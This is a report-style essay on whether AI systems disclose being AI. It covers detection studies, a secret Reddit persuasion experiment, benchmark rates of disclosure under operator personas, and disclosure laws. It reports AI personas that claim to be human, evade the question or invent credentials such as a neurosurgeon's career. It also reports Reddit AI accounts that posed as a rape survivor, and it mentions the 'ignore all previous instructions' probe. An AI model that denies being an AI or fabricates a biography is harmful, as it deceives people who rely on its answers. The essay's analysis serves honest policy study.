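| More positive tone | No clear effect | AI |

Participants who thought a teammate was an AI often wrote that the replies were fast or sounded scripted. Speed was once a reasonable clue, but here the researchers had slowed the AIs down, and across all the groups the AIs took longer to reply than the humans did. Chatty wording misled participants, who took it as a sign of a human even though the AIs used more of it. As with the slang in the Turing test, the AIs had been told to use casual language and seem to have overdone it.

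People might not match the statistical model even if they paid attention to the right things. Few people can count function words while discussing a film plot. The model had also been trained on labelled conversations with AIs that ran on the same instructions, while participants had no labelled examples. It might do much worse against a different system. Participants did seem to notice something, since they rated the AIs slightly less humanlike than the humans (5.10 against 5.40 out of seven), but this hardly affected their verdicts.

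Researchers had found similar mistakes before chatbots became common. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked people to judge short self-descriptions like those in dating and job profiles. Readers took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though AI-written profiles contained them too. Such features are easy to put into a prompt, just as an "um" is easy to put into a phone script. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that the readers' accuracy was 50–52% across six experiments with 4,600 people.

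### Whether practice helps

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) identified five people who often use language models to write or edit. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI-written ones by paraphrasing them or instructing the model to sound human. People who rarely used language models did badly and were overconfident.

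*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) examined how well people can, at best, tell human writing from AI writing. Its 19 annotators were right 87.6% of the time on texts in nine languages. They noticed that the human texts were more concrete and varied, and had more cultural nuance.

These results show that some people can identify AI writing, but they are weaker evidence about everyone else, because the five experts were chosen for performing well and a vote of five is usually more accurate than one person's judgment. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts and couldn't tell which were AI-written, and their performance declined after about 30 texts. In *TURING* (2026), practice improved accuracy by an amount the researchers call practically negligible.

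The evidence from chats is also mixed on whether familiarity with AI helps people recognize it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), an overview of Turing tests, notes that judges with experience or knowledge of language models did better in some earlier tests. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often, and Yan and colleagues found none for people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge.

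Feedback may explain much of the disagreement. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested Czech readers who were told after each answer whether it was right. They started out with wrong ideas about how AIs write, but became more accurate and better at knowing when they were unsure. Someone who asks ChatGPT for drafts every day learns in a similar way, because she always knows who wrote the draft. Someone who scrolls past unlabelled AI text gets no such feedback, and earlier research cited in the preprint of *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* found that this kind of exposure doesn't improve detection.

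The length of the text probably matters too. An article gives a practised reader hundreds of words to notice a habit of style in, while the messages in Jones and Bergen's games could be at most 300 characters long. An editor who can reliably spot an AI-written essay may be no better than anyone else at judging a short message from Emma, such as "sorry about that, let me check".

Familiarity with a particular person might be a better safeguard than familiarity with AI. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of private messages, and tested it on 20 of that person's friends and colleagues. Participants picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When they had to choose between the system and a friend imitating that person, they took the system for the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds,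 both results could be due to chance.

The rules also forbade questions about personal matters unrelated to the set topic, such as what one person had given another for a birthday. In real life, a suspicious friend can ask such questions, but a stranger has no shared past to draw on and has to take a biography on trust.

### Invented lives on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling anyone. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their mind. The AI accounts joined these arguments and posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

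404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that some of the accounts falsely claimed to be a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients or a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. A separate AI searched the earlier posts of the people they were answering and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics so that the replies could be tailored to them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analysed 1,532 of the comments, reports that at least some of the AIs were instructed to disregard ethical implications.

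The forum's moderators told its members about the study in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary of the study, they had cited the danger that malicious actors would use AI to manipulate public opinion. The moderators replied that others had studied this danger without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped the study.

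According to the unpublished draft, as reported in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas. This doesn't show how much the invented biographies contributed, because an AI that answers quickly with a well-organised argument might collect many deltas without one. To isolate their effect, the researchers would have had to compare the same arguments with and without them.

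The draft also said that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. This fits the experiments in which people failed to recognise AIs, but it is weaker evidence because nobody asked the users what they thought. Some may have had doubts without saying so, particularly on a forum with strict rules about civility.

Unlike a name such as Emma, an invented biography can give readers a reason to believe what follows. An AI account can easily write "As a survivor", and the claim also discourages checking. A customer who asks Emma whether she is a real person risks a moment's embarrassment, but someone who asks for proof of a rape risks being cruel to a real survivor.

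A label would have changed this. Willison compared the experiment to an earlier case in which Meta's AI replied in a Facebook group that it had a gifted child with a disability in a New York school programme. That claim was just as false, but the reply was labelled as Meta AI's, so parents could see at once that there was no child.

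## Whether an AI with a human persona admits what it is when asked

A customer who can't tell from a voice or writing style whether Emma is an AI can ask. A human clerk has little reason to answer falsely. But if Emma is an AI, the shop may have told the language model to behave like a 26-year-old from Leeds, in which case the truthful answer doesn't fit the persona. Which answer the customer gets depends on the model, the wording of the question and, above all, the shop's instructions.

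### Playing a role and claiming to be human

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, argue that a model should always say it is an AI when someone asks directly, whatever its persona. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law require AI systems to identify themselves, but the researchers think these laws give too little guidance on what that means during a conversation.

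Their rule separates roles from identity. An AI can truthfully answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", because it can tutor maths, but not to "Are you a human?", whatever persona the operator has written. When asked the second question, it has to say plainly that it is an AI rather than dodge.

Companion apps are a harder case, because their users have chosen an AI that talks like a friend or partner and may not want constant reminders that it is an AI. Under the rule, the AI can answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" and carry on. If the user stops to check that they are talking to an AI, it has to drop the role and confirm this, and can then offer to continue. This lets the user decide when to interrupt the pretence, which they couldn't do if a reminder appeared every ten minutes.

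The rule is less convincing for fiction. Suppose a user asks a model to play a human detective, and a suspect in the story asks the detective whether he is a robot. Taken literally, the rule would make the detective say he is a language model, although the user knows this and is only writing dialogue. It would be sensible to exempt lines in a story that the user set up. When the model can't tell whether a question is part of the story, it should disclose, because deceiving someone who wanted to know is worse than spoiling a scene. The exemption wouldn't cover Emma, because the shop invented her and the customer never agreed to take part in a story.

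A bigger weakness is that a truthful-sounding answer about a role can still mislead. Gausen and colleagues count "Are you a woman?" as a question about a role, since a persona can be female. But a man on a dating site who asks this and gets a yes will conclude he is talking to a human woman. The rule doesn't require disclosure in reply to "How many cats do you have?" either. The researchers wanted a minimum that would suit every use of AI, including role-play. It is a low minimum for people who don't realize they might be talking to an AI, many of whom ask in this indirect way.

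### How people ask

The best evidence on this comes from *REALITYTEST* (2026), a later study that Gausen and Wallbridge also worked on. The researchers first asked 503 people in the UK whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 63% said they had, mostly in customer service. The researchers also read 50 Reddit threads to find rarer and more dangerous cases, such as scams and fake dating profiles.

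They turned these reports into short scenarios and showed them to 784 people in 49 countries. Each scenario ended with a message from the unknown partner, and participants typed or spoke what they would say next to find out what the partner was. The participants gave 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French.

Only 31% of the replies asked directly whether the partner was an AI. Another 18% asked about the partner's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% requested something a machine might not be able to do, such as a video call. About 3% tried a trick, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions. The remaining 37% made no clear attempt to find out. Some of those participants had misunderstood the task, while others tried to check in another way or ended the conversation. About half of the replies that clearly probed were direct questions, so the 31%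 figure probably slightly understates how direct people are.

How people asked depended much more on the situation than on their language or age. They asked directly most often in customer service and least often in the scenarios involving deception. On dating sites they preferred tests such as a video call, probably because a real match might take offence at the question. A rule that requires an AI to disclose what it is only when asked directly therefore protects people least in situations where a lie could do the most harm.

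### How often models disclose

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, and its instructions didn't mention disclosure. A separate language model sorted the answers into clear disclosures, evasions and claims to be human. Only clear disclosures counted towards a model's rate, so at a rate of 20%, the other 80% of answers could be evasions or claims to be human.

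The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, at 92%, followed by rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Google's models were among the lowest for both text and speech. A customer seldom knows which model a shop uses, so she can't tell which of these rates applies to Emma.

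The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. For text, differences in wording accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure and differences between models for 18%. For speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. The language in which the question was asked hardly mattered. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time when asked many of the direct questions. Someone who gets a vague answer therefore has good reason to ask again in different words, although these tests used one question per conversation and can't show how well a second attempt works.

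A developer that tests its model with a short list of similar questions could judge it far too favorably. In their earlier tests, Gausen and colleagues used 20 questions of their own, all fairly formal. When *REALITYTEST* compared such questions, along with 80 written by an AI, with questions from real people, the real people's questions varied much more in meaning.

Models also disclosed less often in the scam and dating scenarios than in customer service, even though nobody had told them to hide anything. People also ask less directly in those scenarios, which makes the problem worse. The effect of speech on disclosure is less clear. Four models that took both tests disclosed between 1 and 10 percentage points less often in speech than in text, but the spoken questions weren't the same as the typed ones. In the earlier tests, GPT-4o had disclosed more often in speech.

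These rates can change quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), so GPT-5.1 is no longer a good guide to what customers of its software will encounter. The jump in disclosure from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 suggests that a developer can improve it a great deal between versions. But Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out earlier, so newer models aren't always better.

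### What an operator's instructions can do

After tests in which the operator only assigned a role, the researchers varied the instructions for the three best text models and the three best speech models. Without a role, the models disclosed that they were AIs in 75% to 91% of cases. With a role, this fell to between 52% and 78%, and it fell again with an instruction to stay in character. A single instruction to conceal that they were AIs reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from close to 90% without a role to below 5% with that instruction.

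Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more often in one scenario and much less often in another.

Gausen and colleagues had found the same pattern in six text models, most of them older. Giving a model a name, a sex and an age alone cut disclosure from almost 100% to under 50% in most cases, and telling it to conceal that it was an AI cut disclosure to below 1.5% in all six. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested a romance-scam persona on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and none of the three ever disclosed that it was an AI.

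These rates determine how much the customer learns from asking. If Emma answers that she is an AI, she almost certainly is one. Any other answer is harder to interpret. Suppose again that AIs run 300 of a channel's 1,000 accounts, and that no human claims to be an AI. The table shows the chance that an account is an AI if it doesn't say so when asked.

| Model behind the AI accounts | AIs that disclose | Chance that an account that doesn't disclose is an AI |
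|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a role | 92% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a role | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with a role | 13% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 told to conceal | 5% at most | 29% |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a customer messaging a shop is dealing with an AI, and she asks whether she is. If the shop uses a model that discloses readily and hasn't told it to hide anything, a denial is strong evidence that she is dealing with a human. If the shop has told the model to conceal what it is, a denial is almost no evidence. The customer can't see the instructions, so she can rely on a denial only as far as she already trusts the shop.

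Gausen and colleagues argue that disclosure built into a model is the only safeguard that an operator can't remove on its own. They hope developers will achieve this, but in their own tests one sentence was enough to remove the disclosure. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked helped little, and disclosure stayed below 25% when the operator's other instructions demanded concealment.

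Researchers have suggested several ways to make disclosure more robust, all of which developers already use for other safety problems. During training, a developer can reward honest answers to questions about whether the model is human, and include personas that demand concealment so that the model learns to disclose what it is even when its name and tone change. The developer can also run a separate program that recognises such questions and replaces evasive answers. The same researchers considered a universal safe phrase that would make any AI identify itself, but decided against it because it would protect only people who had heard of it, and an attacker would know exactly which response to train away.

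Even a model that very reliably admits to being an AI wouldn't stop a determined operator from passing it off as human. A scammer can retrain a model whose weights are free to download, or write a few lines of code that intercept the question and send back a scripted "I'm human" before it reaches the model. But many operators type a persona into a commercial service and wouldn't go to that trouble. Reliable disclosure would also raise q, the chance of catching an unmarked AI, because an inspector could check a shop's helpdesk by asking whether it is an AI.

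### Professional personas and invented careers

Operators often give an AI a profession as well as a name. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how this affects 16 models with freely available weights. Each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, it also answered as an ordinary AI assistant and with no persona. Every conversation contained the same four questions, and 50 conversations for each combination of model and persona gave 19,200 answers.

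The table shows how often the model revealed in its answers that it was an AI, whether by saying so, describing how it was trained or denying that it had human experiences.

| Persona | Answers that revealed an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The average for the four professions was 36.2%. The four questions asked how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify its conclusions. None asked directly whether it was an AI, so a model that stayed in character as a neurosurgeon might still have admitted to being one if asked that question. The percentages therefore can't be compared with those in *REALITYTEST*, and the rule in *Disclosure by Design* didn't require the models to disclose that they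 were AIs.

Some of the answers were still seriously misleading. In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. This challenges the idea that an AI can play any role honestly. An AI can explain a tax rule, so it can act as a tutor or even an adviser, but it can't have trained in a hospital or held a scalpel. A patient who hears about those operations gets a false reason to follow the advice, even if she never thinks to ask whether the surgeon is human. When someone is relying on the advice, invented qualifications should be treated like a claim to be human.

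At the first question, the neurosurgeon persona already revealed that it was an AI far less often than the financial adviser did, in 3.8% of answers compared with 35.4%. The instructions described the neurosurgeon as renowned, with 25 years at top medical centres, and the adviser only as having helped hundreds of clients. The grander biography may have caused much of the difference, so the gap doesn't show that models are less honest about medicine than about money.

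Choosing a bigger model does not solve the problem, because size had little to do with disclosure in the audit. The models tested had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Their average disclosure rates across the four professions ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and models of similar size often differed widely.

In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions, and the share of answers that revealed the model was an AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was role-playing a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%, perhaps because this made staying in character seem like the task.

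The specific permission worked even though nobody asked the models outright what they were, but its effect was uneven. Twelve of the 16 models improved by more than 10 percentage points, while one got worse by 8. An operator that wants its AI doctor or adviser to be open about what it is can start with that one sentence, but should then test it on the model and persona it uses. The tests on concealment show that such a sentence does much less when other instructions contradict it, so it can correct an operator's carelessness but not deliberate deception.

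### What OpenAI's published rules allow

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers a case close to Emma's, in which a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know which model it uses. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, Fred's approved answer is that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred".

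Fred conceals the supplier but not the fact that it is a machine. A company can have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping a supplier secret, just as a supermarket may not say who bakes its own-brand biscuits, and the user usually loses little. It is much harder to think of a good reason for hiding from customers that they are dealing with a machine.

The rule behind the example gives operators more room than the example does. By default, the model should not mislead anyone, whether by stating something false or leaving out something important. Operators can override this default only with an explicit instruction, so a role such as "customer service agent" does not permit the model to claim to be human. If an operator explicitly orders a false answer, under the rule the model should comply "without trying to police the truth", though the rule includes a warning that using the model's output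 to mislead people may break the company's usage policies. By itself, the rule wouldn't stop Emma from claiming to be human on the shop's orders. OpenAI would have to find out and act against the shop's account.

GPT-4o's 13% came from roles with no order to conceal anything, so it falls well short of the default, even if many of the other answers were evasions rather than lies. GPT-5.1's 86% comes much closer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. But when an operator orders concealment, a low rate may mean the model is following the rule about explicit instructions.

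There is a reasonable case for giving operators this much freedom. A model receives only the text of its instructions, and a human persona could belong to a novel, a sales training exercise or a fraud. If every statement a persona made had to be true, the model would be useless for fiction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults, a division meant to give users and operators as much control as safety permits.

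The company's treatment of fiction suggests drawing the line at sincere questions. If a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, the AI provides them, and this doesn't count as lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. A customer who sincerely asks whether Emma is a real person does expect the truth. A fixed rule that covered only sincere questions about being human would restrict the novelist and the sales trainee very little, because they already know they are using an AI.

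OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". For a customer talking to Emma, the important question is whether the model must disclose that it is an AI even if the operator explicitly orders it not to. A developer can punish the shop under a usage policy only after somebody discovers the deception, which may be long after the customer has acted on a false answer. If the shop couldn't override the disclosure rule, and the developer had trained the model to follow it, the customer would get the truth when she asked.

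## What disclosure laws say about names, voices and personas

A customer who asks whether Emma is a real person has to trust the shop and the model behind the chat. Lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China have begun to give her legal rules to rely on as well. Most of these rules require a business to disclose the AI under certain conditions, which differ widely. Few stop the business from giving the AI a human name.

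The table shows how the main tests apply if the shop signs its AI's messages "Emma" and adds no label.

| What triggers the duty to disclose | Law | Does it apply to Emma? |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to deceive | California's BOT Act, since July 2019 | Probably not, in a chat about a missing parcel |
| A risk of misleading a reasonable person | Maine, since September 2025 | Almost certainly |
| The same risk, for companion chatbots | California's SB 243, since January 2026 | No, because customer service bots are exempt |
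| A question from the customer | Utah, since May 2024 | Only once the customer asks |
| The start of a conversation and the passing of time | New York, since November 2025, and Washington State, from January 2027 | No, because these laws cover companion chatbots |
| Any direct interaction, unless it is obvious that an AI is involved | EU AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, though the duty may fall on the shop's supplier |

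### Intent to deceive

California passed its BOT (Bolstering Online Transparency) Act when most bots were simple scripts. The Act forbids anyone to use a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the Act.

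A chat about a missing parcel isn't a sale, so the shop would probably not break this law. If Emma then recommended a paid delivery plan, the shop could still argue that everything she said about the plan was true. The wording leaves it unclear whether a lie about who is speaking also counts as a lie about the content. The Act covers only websites and apps, so it doesn't apply to phone calls. It most likely wouldn't apply to the accounts that the University of Zurich ran on Reddit either, because they weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election.

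Intent is also hard to prove. The shop can say it chose "Emma" to sound friendly, and that may well be true, since people can warm to a human name even when they know it belongs to an AI. A persona prompt telling the model to deny being an AI would be much better evidence, but customers never see the prompt, and an investigator would have to demand it.

Some of this narrowness was deliberate. An earlier version of the bill covered bots far more generally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected, partly because it worried that people wrongly accused of being bots might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human.

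### The risk of misleading a reasonable person

Maine's 2025 law bars a business, whatever its intent, from using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly notifies the consumer that they aren't. If the chatbot had a human first name, a chatty manner and a four-second pause before each reply, the business would find it hard to argue that no reasonable consumer could be misled. The experiments on detection make that argument harder still, because in several of them people asked to tell AI from humans did little better than guessing.

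The same test gives a machine name some legal value. A shop that called its assistant "ParcelBot" and let it answer instantly could plausibly argue that no notice was necessary. Such a law lowers the expected penalty, qF in the inequality R > H − qF, for shops that give their bots machine names and leaves it unchanged for those that don't. A careful lawyer would still recommend a notice, since it takes one line of text and avoids a dispute over whether one was needed.

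California's SB 243 uses nearly the same test for companion chatbots. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, its operator must clearly notify users that it is artificial. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, so Emma doesn't need the notice. An AI girlfriend with the same name would need it, unless the app already made clear that she was artificial.

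### A question from the customer

In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the customer asks, and since a 2025 amendment her request has to be clear and unambiguous. "Are you a real person?" surely qualifies, but "You sound tired, long shift?" surely doesn't, even though it shows that she has been misled into thinking she is talking to a human.

*REALITYTEST* exposed this weakness, since people asked least directly in the scenarios that involved deception. Asking for a video call is a sensible way to check a stranger, but it may not trigger Utah's disclosure duty.

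The law also makes the business responsible for its model's answers. A shop that never told its AI to hide anything could break the rule whenever the model dodged the question, as most models in those tests did at least some of the time. However, Utah protects a business if its AI clearly discloses what it is at the start of the interaction and throughout it. This gives a cautious shop a good reason to label Emma as an AI from the beginning, even though the law doesn't require it.

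Utah requires anyone providing the services of a regulated occupation to disclose the AI at the start of a high-risk interaction, even if no one asks. An interaction is high-risk if, for example, it involves sensitive personal data and advice on medical, legal or financial matters.

### Reminders at fixed times

New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. From January 2027, Washington's HB 2225 will require reminders every three hours, or every hour for minors. Oregon's companion law, described in Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), takes effect on the same date and will let users sue for $1,000 per violation.

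The laws that require a reminder every three hours are aimed at companion apps rather than helpdesks, where chats end long before then. Someone who has downloaded a companion app usually knows that it runs on AI, so the reminder is mainly there in case they lose sight of this during a long and emotional conversation, not to identify the AI. A line of text every three hours probably doesn't do much to prevent that. But the rule is easier to check than a test of intent or of what a reasonable person would think, because anyone can time the reminders.

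Colorado's AI Act of 2024 contained a general duty to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. That duty would have covered Emma. The state repealed and replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires notices when automated technology materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. It does not cover routine customer service triage. It also excludes chatbots that only provide information, if nobody intends them for such decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays them.

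A second Colorado law from the same month comes closer to the old duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires operators of publicly available AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation to tell users, from January 2027, that the service is AI. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) says operators must do so "repetitively and responsively", which appears to combine New York's reminders with Utah's answer on request. This law may not cover Emma either. An AI-written summary on BillTrack50's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) lists "commerce-related assistance" among the exceptions, and if that is accurate, a shop's helpdesk may well be exempt.

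An American customer's right to know whether she is talking to an AI depends heavily on where she lives and what the chat is for. States have focused on companion chatbots, where the feared harm is emotional dependence, and have mostly left ordinary commerce alone, with Maine the clearest exception.

### What the EU requires from the start

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where this is already obvious, or to certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as one used in undercover work. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still tell people that it is an AI.

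The article is short, and most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them. The European Commission (2026) approved the text on 20 July but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

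In the July text, the Commission sorts possible disclosures into those that can work and those that are insufficient alone.

| What the customer sees or hears | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|
| "You are interacting with an AI system", prominently placed in the chat | Usually |
| "This is an AI-powered assistant", spoken at the start of a call | Usually |
| The word "assistant" without more | No |
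| A tone or other sound | No |
| A notice in the terms and conditions | No |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No |
| A watermark that only software can read | No |

Based on the third row, "Google Assistant" on a caller ID would not be sufficient disclosure in Europe, but "AI assistant" should be.

The Commission also rejects "human-like representations that may mislead users" as a means of disclosure, but it doesn't ban them. A shop may keep the name Emma and the portrait as long as a clear notice appears no later than the first message. The experiments suggest that the name keeps most of its value to the shop when such a notice is shown.

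"ParcelBot" isn't on the Commission's list, and a shop that relied on the name alone would be taking a risk. Many customers would understand it, but the Commission wants people to be *explicitly* informed that their counterpart is not human, and a name that works by convention informs only those who know the convention. The hidden initials of Amy Ingram, the scheduling bot, would clearly fail. Today its makers would also have to make sure that the stranger on the email thread learned whose diary it was managing, because an AI agent has to disclose whom it is acting for as well as what it is.

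One notice at the start is probably enough in most cases, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companions, health and financial advice, and complaints handling. A customer whose parcel is missing is arguably making a complaint, so Emma might need a label that stays visible throughout. The Commission also recommends repeating the disclosure during long phone calls, particularly after an interruption. This would help someone who takes over the phone halfway through.

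### When the customer asks, or is plainly confused

Like Utah's rule, the EU guidelines require an AI to disclose what it is whenever someone asks, but in the EU this is in addition to the notice at the start.

The Commission says disclosure is also due when the conversation makes it reasonable to assume that the person is likely to be misled or confused. This covers many of the indirect questions that the rule in *Disclosure by Design* left out. If a customer asks Emma how many cats she has, or hopes she gets home safely after her shift, the model should correct the mistake without waiting for a direct question.

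This rule is better for customers but much harder to follow. A language model can easily recognise the question "Are you a human?", but it takes judgement to tell whether a polite remark shows that someone mistakes the chatbot for a person. Plenty of people wish a chatbot good night knowing what it is. A provider that wanted to be safe would have its model mention being an AI too often, which is a small nuisance in a helpdesk chat and a larger one in a companion app.

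Models often fail even the easy version when an operator has told them to conceal what they are, so it matters who is responsible. The Act puts the duty on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The supplier must therefore have built in the disclosure if the shop uses a finished chatbot, but the duty falls on the shop if it developed Emma itself.

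The common arrangement lies in between. A shop rents access to a general model, writes a persona prompt and puts the result on its website under its own brand. In the Commission's example, a business becomes a provider by modifying someone else's system with new training data, so it is unclear whether writing a persona prompt is enough. But the Commission also wants people to be informed throughout a system's life, whoever deploys it. A supplier may not meet that standard if its chatbot stops disclosing that it is an AI whenever a shop's prompt tells it to.

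Article 50(1) does not cover companies that make only the underlying model. The Commission still encourages them to build in ways of identifying AI interactions, and says that for the most powerful models such measures may be part of the companies' wider duty to limit risks. This falls well short of requiring every model to answer truthfully when asked whether it is an AI.

### Chats that fall outside the EU rule

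The duty applies only when a person deals with the AI directly. If an employee asks a chatbot for an apology, reads it and sends it to the customer under his own name, nobody has to disclose anything under Article 50(1). This is reasonable if he has reviewed the text and will answer for it. But a shop could try to avoid the duty by paying one person to click "send" on hundreds of AI replies an hour. According to the Commission, the mere possibility of human intervention doesn't remove the duty, and a service that mixes AI and human replies must identify the AI ones unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them. It is unclear how long a proper review takes.

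The same reasoning applies to a patient who types her own words and has a clone of her old voice read them aloud. The person she calls is dealing with her, not an AI, so this part of the Act doesn't require her to disclose the use of AI.

Simple rule-based responders aren't AI systems under the Act. A modern ELIZA that matched keywords and signed itself "Emma" might therefore need no label in the EU, though it would need one in Maine, where the law covers "any other computer technology". A script that crude would fool few people for long, so the gap in the EU rules is not very serious.

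Systems that exist solely for research are also exempt. The Commission gives the example of scientists who build a talking AI to test whether people can tell it from a human, since telling them would ruin the experiment. Research ethics still apply, so a repeat of the Reddit study might be exempt from Article 50 and still break the rules on consent that were at issue in the original.

Other European law still applies in all these cases. Consumer law, for example, may require a company that sells subscriptions to an AI companion to tell customers before they sign up that the companion runs on AI, because that is an essential feature of what they are buying. This duty can apply even where the AI would be obvious in use.

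### Why the obviousness exception shrinks

The EU's *obviousness exception* removes the duty to disclose where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise that they were dealing with an AI. The provider has to show that the exception applies. In Maine, somebody has to show that the chat might mislead a reasonable consumer. A chat that leaves people unsure could therefore go unlabelled in Maine if nobody can prove that risk, but it needs a notice in the EU.

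Names, voices and personas affect whether the exception applies. The Commission lists writing and speech patterns, a robotic or "genuine human-sounding" voice, and a profile picture of a human among the things that affect how obvious it is that an interaction is artificial. Emma's portrait and lower-case messages don't disclose anything, and they also undermine the shop's argument that no disclosure was needed.

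The Commission would allow the exception only if an average member of the likely audience had "almost no doubt left" that an AI was replying. It gives no number, but a rough calculation shows that the standard is demanding. If "almost no doubt" means 99%, and AIs run 30% of the accounts in a channel, as in the earlier examples, a sign would need a likelihood ratio of 231 to raise the odds from 3:7 to 99:1.

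Few signs come anywhere near that. Even the machine name in the earlier example, common among AIs and rare among humans, had a ratio of only 60. In Lavan and colleagues' experiment, a verdict of "AI" had a ratio of 3.1 in the group that heard generic AI voices mixed with real ones, and 1.1 in the separate group that heard clones mixed with real ones. The flat, buzzing speech of an old phone menu would easily have had a high enough ratio, since almost no human sounds like that. The exception depends on what people can recognise, so as developers remove such flaws, fewer systems qualify for it and more need a notice, even if the law doesn't change.

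If AIs ran 95% of helpdesk chats and everyone knew it, the odds that a customer was talking to one would start at 19 to 1, and a weaker sign, with a ratio of just over 5, would be enough. The Commission has largely rejected the argument a shop could make from this, that any sensible customer now assumes she is talking to a machine. In its view, knowing that chatbots exist doesn't mean recognising one when it replies, and it lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that do *not* qualify for the exception. The Turing tests support this view, because judges who knew that one partner was an AI still often picked the wrong one.

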